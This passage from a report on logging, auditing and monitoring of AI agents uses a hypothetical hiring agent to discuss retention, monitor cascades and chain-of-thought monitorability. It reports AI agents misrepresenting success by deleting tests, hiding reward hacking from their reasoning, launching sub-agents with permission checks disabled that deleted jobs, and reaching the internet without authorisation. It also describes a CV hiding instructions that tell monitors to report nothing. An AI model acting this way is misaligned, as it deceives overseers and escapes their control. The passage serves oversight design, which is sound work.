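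Companies also make general promises, such as "a recruiter approves every rejection". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. To make its promise checkable, a company could state that before the agent sent each rejection email in January, a signed-in recruiter had approved rejecting that applicant for that vacancy, as version 3 of the company's policy requires. An auditor would compare the agent's log with the records of the approval server and the mail server.

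If the approval records were complete, a single rejection without an approval would disprove the claim. To confirm the claim, the auditor would have to match every rejection to an approval. If the approval server had lost an hour of data, the auditor could not tell whether rejections that depended on that hour had been approved. In an invented example by Zhao and colleagues, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation from a chat window, but the approval server has no matching approval. The confirmation does not count as an approval, because the agent's own interface wrote it and it was not tied to a particular recipient and attachment.

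### Six months of personal data

With ten steps per session and 8 kB per step, 40,000 sessions a day produce 3.2 GB of logs daily, or about 586 GB over 183 days, which fits on one ordinary disk. Protecting the log against tampering would add only about 205 MB of storage and 19 seconds of processing a day, based on the 512 bytes and 48 microseconds per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured.

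Many agents resend the whole conversation to the model at every step, so a log that stores everything they send holds many copies of the same text. If each step adds 8 kB, a ten-step session takes 8 + 16 + … + 80 = 440 kB instead of 80 kB, and six months of sessions take 3.2 TB. Storing each text once and referring to it by its hash avoids this.

Storage costs are therefore no reason to log only a sample of sessions. Personal data is the harder problem. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the log contains the data it is supposed to protect. Six months of full logs would hold employment histories from more than seven million sessions.

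Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act set a minimum of six months for keeping logs. But Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. These rules also apply to logs. According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for storing excessive information about people's deletion requests in its logs.

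The two laws conflict less than they seem to. The AI Act requires logs that serve certain purposes, not a full copy of every CV, and its retention rule gives way to data protection law. The second company can reconcile the two by linking each field to one of the Act's purposes and giving a separate reason for anything it keeps longer, such as the time limit for discrimination claims. It can't cite the Act's logging duty as its legal reason until that duty takes effect in December 2027. The privacy association IAPP reported in June 2026 that the Commission and the EU's data protection authorities were preparing joint guidelines on the two laws, which could be final by the end of the year.

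### Separate stores, access and deletion

The most useful measure is to divide the log into separate stores, each with its own retention period and permitted readers. The schedule below is one possibility for the hiring agent. Only the six-month minimum comes from the AI Act.

| Store | Contents | Keep for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Entries like the one above, with pseudonyms and hashes | 12 months | Engineers, auditors |
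| Text store | CVs, prompts, answers, any reasoning | 6 months | The monitor; investigators with a case number |
| Identity table | The name behind each pseudonym | 6 months | Two named employees |
| Debugging data | Duplicates and technical details that serve none of the Act's purposes | 30 days | Engineers on duty |
| Disputed cases | A copy of one applicant's trace | Until the case ends | The investigator and legal staff |
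| Access log | Who opened which text, when and why | 12 months | The data protection officer |

Replacing names with pseudonyms reduces the harm if an engineer's account is stolen, but the entries remain personal data as long as someone can link them to an applicant. The company needs that link for the first six months, partly because applicants have a right to see their data. Deleting the identity table and the texts after that removes the most direct ways to identify people, although a rare combination of details can still reveal who someone is.

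Staged deletion works with a hash chain only if the chain covers hashes of the texts rather than the texts themselves. The company can then delete a CV and still verify the chain. Someone can check a guess at a short text, such as an email address, by hashing the guess and comparing it with the stored hash, so the program should add a secret random value to short texts before hashing them.

Encryption can limit which events an auditor is able to read. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate key for each event from one master secret, so a company can give an auditor the keys to selected events without opening the rest. Deleting a key does not erase the event, because the company could derive the key again. The company also has to delete the encrypted text, including in backups, or else use an independent random key for each applicant and destroy that key.

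The company also needs evidence of what it deleted. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) treats retention and deletion policies as part of record-keeping. An entry with the time, the rule applied and the number of items removed is enough, and it should not repeat any of the deleted data.

Access to the texts should be logged too. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a workable arrangement for the conversations the company retains. By default, no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't change. The second company could adopt the same rule and put a different team in charge of the access log.

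### What the developer keeps

The prompts and answers also pass through the developer's servers, where the developer's terms apply. Under a zero data retention contract, the developer does not store a customer's prompts and answers after responding to a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want such a contract because it leaves one fewer copy of confidential data with another company.

Developers have a safety reason for keeping the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Neither question is alarming by itself, but together they may reveal a planned attack. A system that checks each request and then discards it can't link the two.

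Anthropic excludes its strongest models from zero data retention by default. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept prompts and outputs for at least 30 days for the models listed in its *Covered Models*, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Axios reported that the company expected the decision to be "unpopular with customers".

Anthropic has since made an exception that lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. The exception is supposed to last until they can switch to a new system, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The system can keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for patterns of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer. The company planned to introduce the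 system in phases from the fall of 2026.

The second company may not qualify for the exception, because it sells its agent to employers rather than only using it internally. However, Anthropic allows certain products built on its models to offer zero data retention to their own eligible business customers, under separately agreed terms.

OpenAI allows zero data retention for its strongest models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, August 2026) announced an automated check that looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of a warning unless the customer chooses to share more. However, under its API documentation, OpenAI can make models ineligible for zero data retention for specific customers, with written notice. One form of this restriction, meant for severe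 risks, allows OpenAI's staff to read content that its classifiers have flagged.

OpenAI normally keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days unless the customer has a special arrangement. Some features store more. Both companies' hosted services for running agents keep data until the customer deletes it, even if the customer has a zero data retention contract. The second company could therefore lose the protection for its applicants' data by moving its agent to the developer's hosted service.

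Zero data retention also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that its software identifies as possible child sexual abuse material. Legal duties can also override deletion. In its response to the New York Times' demands for user data, OpenAI wrote that it removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

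The second company still has its own duty to keep logs under all of these terms. The developer may delete its copy after 30 days, and under zero data retention it normally keeps none. The second company therefore has to save its own record of the prompt, the answer and the model version as soon as each call returns.

Zero data retention also weakens the evidence, because it removes the independent copy against which an auditor could check the company's log. OpenAI's interface has a setting that stores responses for later retrieval, but OpenAI always treats it as off under zero data retention. An auditor could then not compare the log with the provider's copies, as Dai and colleagues did.

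The second company can accept 30 days of retention and compare the developer's records with its own during that time, or choose zero data retention and have an outside firm run the gateway that records its calls. Accepting retention is cheaper and gives the auditor a copy that the second company can't alter. With zero retention, the developer doesn't keep applicants' CVs, but the outside firm has to process them. The outside gateway is probably the better choice for the hiring agent if the firm stores only hashes, trace numbers and times, because an auditor can still detect missing or altered calls without another company holding a six-month archive of CVs.

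## Monitoring a model in use

The hiring agent adds 400,000 entries to its log every day, far more than people could read, so monitoring has to work as a series of filters. A program that needs little compute screens every session and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger model. People read whatever that model can't clear, and someone with the authority to act decides what to do. Before building the filters, the second company has to decide what they should look for.

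### What to detect

Misuse and unauthorised actions usually leave evidence in a single trace. An applicant may hide an instruction to the model in a CV, a recruiter may use the agent to look up a former partner, or an agent that has permission only to save scores may send a rejection. A monitor that reads the whole session can catch all of these. Opening a file and sending an email are harmless on their own, but together they can leak an applicant's records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring of whole sessions after a model built for long tasks failed in internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed.

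Unfair outcomes and falling quality can be detected only by comparing many sessions. Suppose the agent recommends 300 of 1,000 younger applicants but only 200 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants over 50. Each of the 800 rejections in the older group may look reasonable, so a monitor that reads one session at a time would find nothing wrong. To detect falling quality, the company could have the agent score the same 200 old applications every night and look for changes in the scores. That would add 0.5% to its traffic and quickly reveal a model update that had shifted them.

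Over-reliance by staff is harder to measure. If recruiters rarely overrule the agent, either its scores are good or the recruiters have stopped checking them. With the employer's agreement, the company could add a few invented applications with plainly wrong scores and count how many the recruiters correct. It shouldn't rely on hiring results alone, because recruiters who follow the scores will hire the people the agent preferred, which makes the agent look accurate. Rao and colleagues list feedback loops between people and AI as difficult to capture.

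Any list of problems drawn up in advance will leave out the ones nobody expected. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes looking for these in users' reactions, such as a recruiter typing "this is the wrong candidate". A reasoning model reads the reactions, detects that something went wrong and tries to diagnose it. Applicants never see the session and can't react to it, so the company also needs a complaints channel for them.

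### How many alarms are real

Because most sessions are harmless, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is harmful, or 4 of the 40,000 a day. The first screen has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%:

- harmful sessions flagged: 0.95 × 4 = 3.8
- harmless sessions flagged: 0.01 × 39,996 ≈ 400

The screen therefore raises about 404 flags a day, and fewer than 1% of them identify harmful sessions. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 34 hours of work a day, and reviewers would probably start to skim because they would find so few harmful sessions.

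The company can instead send the 404 flagged sessions to a stronger model with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. If the two stages make their errors independently, the second stage flags 0.90 × 3.8 ≈ 3.4 harmful sessions and 0.02 × 400 = 8 harmless ones. People can read these 11 or so flagged sessions in less than an hour, and almost a third of them are harmful. However, the overall detection rate falls to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, so about four harmful sessions a week go undetected.

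These results depend heavily on how common harmful sessions are, and published rates vary widely. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, the company's monitoring found that Claude Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions and was clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%. Both figures omit whatever the monitor missed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, reports on 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% severe cases of misrepresenting success, such as an agent claiming to have converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them.

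If 2% of the hiring agent's sessions were harmful, the same screen would flag 760 harmful sessions and 392 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A vendor can therefore make a monitor look precise by testing it on data with many harmful cases. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. That ratio would be much worse in traffic where misbehaviour is rarer.

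The company can detect some faults with an exact rule. For example, if the agent attaches one applicant's assessment to another applicant's file, a program can detect this by comparing two applicant numbers in the log. This check needs no judgement and should raise almost no false alarms. The company should write such rules for every fault it can define precisely, and use models to look for the others.

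### When both stages make the same mistakes

The second stage's errors are unlikely to be independent of the first's, because a harmless session that one monitor flags is often odd enough that another would flag it too. For example, both might flag a security engineer's CV because it describes attacks on language models. The table shows how much this overlap in errors matters.

| Arrangement | Flags a day | Real ones | Reading time |
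|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 404 | 3.8 | 34 hours |
| Second stage repeats 2% of the screen's false alarms (independent errors) | 11 | 3.4 | 1 hour |
| Second stage repeats 20% of them | 83 | 3.4 | 7 hours |
| Second stage repeats all of them | 403 | 3.4 | 34 hours |

In the last case, the company pays for a second model that saves no work and discards some of the real cases.

Shared misses have a different effect. A session reaches a person only if both stages flag it, so a miss by either stage keeps it from review. If the second stage's misses include all of the screen's, overall detection is 90%, slightly better than with independent errors. Shared misses are dangerous when a company runs two monitors side by side and expects each to catch what the other misses. With miss rates of 5% and 10%, the two monitors would together miss 0.5% of harmful sessions if their errors were independent,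 but 5% if the weaker monitor missed everything the stronger one did.

An attacker can also deliberately make both monitors miss the same problem. A CV could contain hidden text instructing any model that reads it to report no problem. Both monitors might then fail on nearly every such CV, even if their average detection rates are good. The company can reduce this risk by giving the monitors different evidence, for instance by showing one of them only the tool calls and database changes, not the CV.

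The company should measure the second stage's false alarms on sessions that the screen has flagged, since a random test set would understate them. It can't realistically measure misses by reading unflagged sessions. In the example, the screen misses one harmful session every five days, among the almost 200,000 it doesn't flag in that time. Reading 400 random unflagged sessions a day would turn up a miss about once every 16 months. The company can estimate the detection rate much sooner by planting sessions it knows are harmful. If the monitor catches 95 of 100, its true detection rate for cases of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%. The methods listed in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) include tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming.

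### Blocking now or reviewing later

A monitor that blocks has to finish its check before the agent acts. It can prevent harm, but with a 1% false alarm rate it would also stop about 400 harmless sessions a day. A monitor that reviews sessions afterwards causes no delay and can spend longer on each one, but the harm may already have happened.

For the hiring agent, the choice should depend on whether the action can be undone. The company can correct a wrong score as long as nobody has relied on it, so later review is usually enough. It can't unsend a rejection email, but it could hold flagged rejections until the second stage, and if necessary a person, has cleared them. An applicant who hears an hour later loses almost nothing. Delay would be a much bigger problem in a customer service chat, where the user is waiting for an answer.

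It helps to check an action at the point where it takes effect. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists monitoring of both coding sessions and pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The equivalent of a pull request check for the hiring agent is a check at the mail server, which every rejection has to pass through no matter how the agent produced it.

A company also needs a rule for alarms that nobody can resolve quickly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) sets one for OpenAI's internal research. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the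 activity.

Without such a rule, an uncertain reviewer is likely to let the agent continue, particularly when stopping it is expensive. But in an hour, the hiring agent would complete almost 1,700 more sessions at its average rate, so the second company would still need to block actions it can't reverse.

Sometimes the right response is to stop a user and leave the agent running. The cybersecurity section of OpenAI's March 2026 system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, lists both a conversation monitor and enforcement against individual actors. If a recruiter keeps looking up former partners, the second company should suspend that recruiter's account and leave the agent available to everyone else.

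A monitoring system needs separate settings for blocking requests and for recording them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one setting, meant for internal use, stopped the system from blocking dangerous biology requests from about 50,000 contractors. The same setting stopped it from recording which requests it would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. Anthropic later ran a newer model over the transcripts it still had. The model flagged 62 transcripts that were not from red-teaming, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

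A monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one that has nothing to report. The second company can tell the difference by sending a daily test session that should trigger an alarm and treating a missing alarm as a fault.

### Full coverage or a sample

How much traffic to examine depends on how rare the problem is. A random 1% sample of the hiring agent's sessions would include a harmful one only about every 25 days, even if the reviewer never made a mistake. The same sample is adequate for common problems. If 5% of sessions contain a minor scoring error, 400 sessions will include about 20 with an error, enough to notice a change within days. The company should therefore screen every session for rare, serious harm and use samples to track quality.

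Anthropic has monitored different parts of its internal traffic at very different rates. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor examined every completion with extended reasoning from common agent tools, and 5% of other completions with extended reasoning that showed signs of tool use. A second monitor, which also read the prompts, examined 25% of consequential tool calls by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest. A further stage filtered out false alarms and passed about 50 cases a week to human researchers.

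The blogger notes that the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all took place in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, the chance of sampling at least one of ten harmful runs is about 2%. Such sampling can help estimate how common a behaviour is, but it is a poor way to catch a particular agent.

Some traffic was not monitored at all. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

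Anthropic said in April that it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported in late August that the company had since improved its monitoring and its containment systems.

If a company keeps its transcripts, it can also search all of them later. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that Anthropic ran after models in cybersecurity tests had reached the open internet without authorisation. A first stage reduced the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for closer review. One person would have needed about 400 working years to read those at five minutes each, so Anthropic used its own models to help establish what had happened. The company disclosed four incidents, including one from January that it found only in August. Searching afterwards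 can explain an incident and reveal others like it but, as that delay shows, it comes too late to prevent them.

### What developers run, and what it costs

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and long-running sessions, concentrating on the uses it considered riskiest. After its agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the company extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, it also began requiring monitoring whenever Astra, a stronger, then-unreleased model, used tools.

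Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass suspicious activity to larger automated systems, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. By October, OpenAI was describing four automated layers (activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation), followed by a human response.

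OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the model use being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the figure covers internal research, that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers, and that it hasn't disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors. The figure therefore can't show how much monitoring adds to OpenAI's total costs, and it may not apply to a product like the hiring agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for internal and external use.

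The second company's costs would depend mainly on how many sessions the stronger model reviews. If reviewing a session costs ten times as much as running it, reviewing all 40,000 sessions would make the total bill eleven times as high, whereas reviewing only the 404 flagged ones would add about 10%.

Anthropic has found a way to screen customers' conversations for misuse with little extra computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of request it is, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with one sentence of explanation. Little extra computation is needed because Claude has already processed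 the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false alarms. Those percentages measure agreement with another monitor, so self-assessment could catch a lower share of all harmful conversations. A user who persuades the model that a request is innocent may also persuade it to report the conversation as innocent. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. They sensibly use it as one layer among several.

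Google DeepMind's published work on misuse follows the same pattern of a low-compute screen and a stronger second stage. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, compares it with a similar system from Anthropic. Both begin with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and send uncertain cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes read every layer and classify the request and answer together, while Google DeepMind's probe reads one middle layer and classifies only the request. Anthropic's system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's screens for help with cyberattacks.

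Anthropic's system did well against red-teamers. Google DeepMind worked on a harder subject, where known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried. Neither system is designed to catch a model that misbehaves on its own initiative. While the second company rents the model, it couldn't copy either system because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

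### Seeing patterns without reading conversations

Staff can answer some questions about how people use a product in general without reading anyone's conversation. In a typical privacy-preserving analysis, a model summarises each session without names or other identifying details, a program groups similar summaries, and staff see only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic used privacy-preserving analysis to study how people worked with its coding tool, covering about 235,000 people and 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

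The second company could learn in this way, without anyone opening an employee's file, that several employers had started using the hiring agent to choose whom to dismiss, a use it had never tested. The company could then change its instructions, its tests or its contracts. But the minimum group size that protects individuals also hides rare events. If staff see only groups of at least 50 sessions, a fault that occurs four times a day may never appear in a daily report.

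### Who can see what

How the second company obtains its model determines who is able to monitor it.

| Source of the model | What the developer can see | What the second company can see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Prompts, answers, internal activity and patterns across customers, within its retention terms | Its own prompts, answers, tools and results |
| A cloud company that resells access | Whatever the contract lets it see, possibly only total usage | The same as above |
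| Downloaded weights | Nothing, unless users choose to report | Everything, including full reasoning and internal activity |

A developer that hosts its own model can notice misuse spread over many accounts and victims. In 2025, Anthropic disrupted a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding tool against roughly thirty organisations, each of which could see only the attack on itself. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes further cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company has also caught attackers using stolen customer accounts or keys. In several cases it could do this only by looking across many requests over time, which is one reason it restricts zero data retention.

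The developer doesn't see the consequences, however. Its servers record that the model returned a score of 62, but not that the recruiter ignored it or that the applicant later complained. The second company has that information but may see less of the model's reasoning. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic summarises Claude Fable 5's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase passages of 50 to 500 tokens between tool calls, to make it harder for rivals to train models on the text. A customer's monitor then has to judge the agent partly from paraphrases. Tests before release have to determine whether even the original reasoning is reliable enough to monitor.

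When a cloud company resells access to a model and runs it on its own servers, the prompts may never reach the developer. Each company involved could then assume that another is watching for misuse. Their contracts should state which one monitors use and how soon it must warn the others. An attacker who spreads requests over two clouds may still go unnoticed if neither cloud company shares what it sees.

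### Whether an open release can meet a monitoring condition

The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use their copies, so it can't meet a requirement to monitor use itself. Opponents of open release consider this reason enough not to release the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. Someone planning an attack can run the model privately, remove its safeguards by further training and leave out any monitor that came with it. If the developer discovers a danger later, it can't recall the copies or turn on better monitoring, which it could do if the model ran only on its own servers.

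Defenders can answer that companies can monitor the products they build, whoever holds the weights. EU law makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for monitoring it, and the second company could do this very well with a downloaded model. It could run its own activation probes and keep the full reasoning. It could also store the exact version that scored an applicant and repeat a disputed assessment years later, without sending any CVs to the developer. For ordinary faults in a known product, open weights may even allow better monitoring than a hosted model does.

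Supporters of open release can also point out that hosted models get less scrutiny than the argument against open release assumes, because Anthropic checks only a sample of traffic and some customers have zero data retention. Another common argument is that withholding one model achieves little if an attacker can download a similar one. The blogger who read Anthropic's risk report considers the freely available GLM 5.3 as capable as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but that opinion isn't based on a test. The argument also fails for the first model with a new dangerous ability, because no substitute exists yet.

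Whether open weights are compatible with a monitoring requirement depends on the harm the requirement is meant to prevent. A regulator concerned about unfair hiring can accept open weights and require each provider to monitor its own system. If the concern is help with weapons or large cyberattacks, the developer should assess the release as if nobody will monitor the model, because the most dangerous users won't monitor their own use. If the developer considers the risk acceptable only because a monitor will catch misuse, it should keep the model on servers where somebody can monitor it.

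Developers lose sight of how downloaded models are used, but they can partly make up for this. They can offer the model through their own servers for some months before publishing the weights. This would reveal common faults and unexpected uses, but less about deliberate attacks, since attackers may wait for the download. Incident forms and bug bounties, which the EU's Code of Practice suggests, also work for downloaded models, but they depend on users who want to help.

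Many customers will rent an open-weight model from a hosting company because they lack the hardware to run it, and that company can monitor them much as the original developer would. Legislators could require large hosts to do this. That would cover much commercial use, but not use by a capable group with its own computers.

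## Testing before release whether a model can be monitored

A monitor that catches 95% of harmful sessions with one model may catch far fewer with the next. If the developer replaces the model behind the hiring agent, the monitor's code stays the same but the text it reads changes. The new model may write less before it scores a CV, use phrases the monitor handles badly, or arrive at a score without writing any reasoning. The monitor might then raise fewer alarms, and the second company could mistake this for better behaviour. Companies therefore have to test every new model's monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why.

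Much of the testing concerns the chain of thought, because an action alone often has several explanations. If the hiring agent gives a 58-year-old applicant 40 points out of 100, she may lack a required skill, or the model may have marked her down for her age. The model's reasoning may show which explanation is behind the score. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that a monitor can't easily tell from actions alone whether a model did badly on a test on purpose or from inability. OpenAI has also said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July if the monitor had been running, as Davies and Bearman report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

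OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in a model's written reasoning. Training doesn't penalise what the model writes in its reasoning, and it favours reasoning that leads to good answers, so the important steps tend to appear in the text.

The first reason no longer applies if a developer rewards or punishes the reasoning itself. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, quotes results from a small training experiment that did this, reported in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%, so anyone who counted only those words would have wrongly concluded that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2%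 to 36.4%.

### Five conditions and how to measure them

In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman treat chain-of-thought monitoring as a sequence of five conditions. They scored 21 possible indicators for qualities such as informativeness and ease of verification, then chose one for each condition. If several indicators worsen at once, the earliest broken condition in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed.

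Monitoring a model's written reasoning requires that the model produce such reasoning and need it for complex work. Researchers have already built models that reason partly or wholly in internal states. Such a model could still write a chain of thought while doing much of its reasoning internally. The proposed indicator is whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture. Testers can also measure the model's reliance on written reasoning directly by turning it off and seeing how difficult a task the model still completes. Davies and Bearman mention a related proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues, under which developers would report the longest computation a model can perform without any readable intermediate step.

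The second company first needs to make a simpler check of whether its monitor receives any reasoning. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, the API (the interface that customers' software calls) left out up to 80% of the reasoning summaries. A monitor that relied on those summaries would have had little to read.

The reasoning must also be readable. Testers calibrate a language model's ratings against people's, then use the model to rate passages from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Developers would report the mean rating for each type of task. But the mean can be high even when the passages that matter most are unreadable. If 95% of passages score 4 and the other 5% score 0, the mean is still 3.8, so a company should also ask for the share of low ratings.

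Even clear reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A model can settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, although the words don't describe that computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. No single test detects all three problems, so Davies and Bearman propose a set:

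- A cue test adds something that changes the answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions it.
- A perturbation test alters or removes part of the reasoning and checks whether performance falls as expected.
- A paraphrasing test rewords the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If performance falls, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

A cue test for the hiring agent could use pairs of applications that are identical except for a recruiter's note praising the applicant in one of them. Suppose the note raises the score in 40 of 100 pairs, and the model's reasoning mentions the note in 30 of those 40. The reasoning would then be faithful to this cue 75% of the time. The other 60 pairs don't count because the note didn't affect the score, so the model had no influence to report. The company could run the same test with dates of birth, which matter more than recruiters'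 notes.

A developer can also look for hidden influences inside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one session, an early version of the model wrote that its new game strategy had won "in my runs", although it couldn't run anything. The tool's readings for those words described an invented experiment. Such readings can be wrong too, but they don't depend on the model's own account. The second company can't use this method on a rented model.

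Next, a monitor must be able to use the evidence to catch harm. The indicator is the share of harmful behaviours that the monitoring system misses in standard scenarios. A monitor can fail here even when the reasoning is clear and faithful, for instance by accepting the model's argument that an action was permitted. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose any material differences between the monitor they tested and the one they run. This is sensible because a developer could test a large model as the monitor and then use a smaller one to save money. Developers also test their monitors against models that are trying to evade detection.

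Finally, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions must catch more than one that sees only the actions. Testers give the same cases to three monitors, one that sees only actions, one that sees only reasoning, and one that sees both. If the actions-only monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful sessions and the monitor that sees both catches 85, the reasoning adds 25 percentage points, which the report calls uplift. Uplift can shrink because the reasoning has become less informative or because action monitoring has improved, so it is hard to interpret without the two detection rates. A fall from 25 points to 10 is a problem if the monitor that sees both now catches only 70 sessions, but not if it still catches 85 and the actions-only monitor now catches 75.

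### OpenAI's 24 test environments

In December 2025, OpenAI published the most systematic attempt up to then to measure these things, a set of 13 evaluations with 24 environments. In each environment a model performs a task, and a monitor, itself a model, answers a question about what the first model did. The testers then compare the monitor's answer with what they know to be true. The evaluations are of three types:

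- In an intervention evaluation, testers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- A process evaluation uses tasks with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a certain theorem, and asks which steps the model took.
- An outcome-property evaluation concerns something that testers can measure reliably in the result. For example, they can check whether a model cheated on a coding task and ask whether the monitor noticed.

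Some of the tasks involve no misbehaviour. They test whether a monitor can follow ordinary reasoning, and they remain useful even if better-behaved models produce few harmful cases to detect.

OpenAI's g-mean² score multiplies a monitor's detection rate by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 90% of the cases it should flag and clears 80% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by flagging everything, since it would clear no negative cases and score 0. Flipping a coin would score 0.25.

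The score weights the two kinds of error equally, so it is better suited to comparing models than to making decisions about a product. A monitor with the rates 0.8 and 0.9 also scores 0.72. On the hiring agent's 40,000 daily sessions, almost all of them harmless, a monitor that clears 80% of harmless sessions would raise about 8,000 false alarms a day, and one that clears 90% would raise about 4,000. Neither monitor would be usable alone, and they would have the same score even though one creates twice as much work as the other.

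In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Results varied by subject, and monitors did very badly on one task about sycophancy, in which a model bends its answer to please the user. An AI hiring agent could plausibly bend its answers to please a recruiter.

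Reasoning length and reinforcement learning are both relevant to choosing a model that can be monitored. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor, probably because it gave the monitor more evidence. Reinforcement learning had little effect on monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, apart from an improvement early in training. OpenAI warned that this might not hold for much larger runs.

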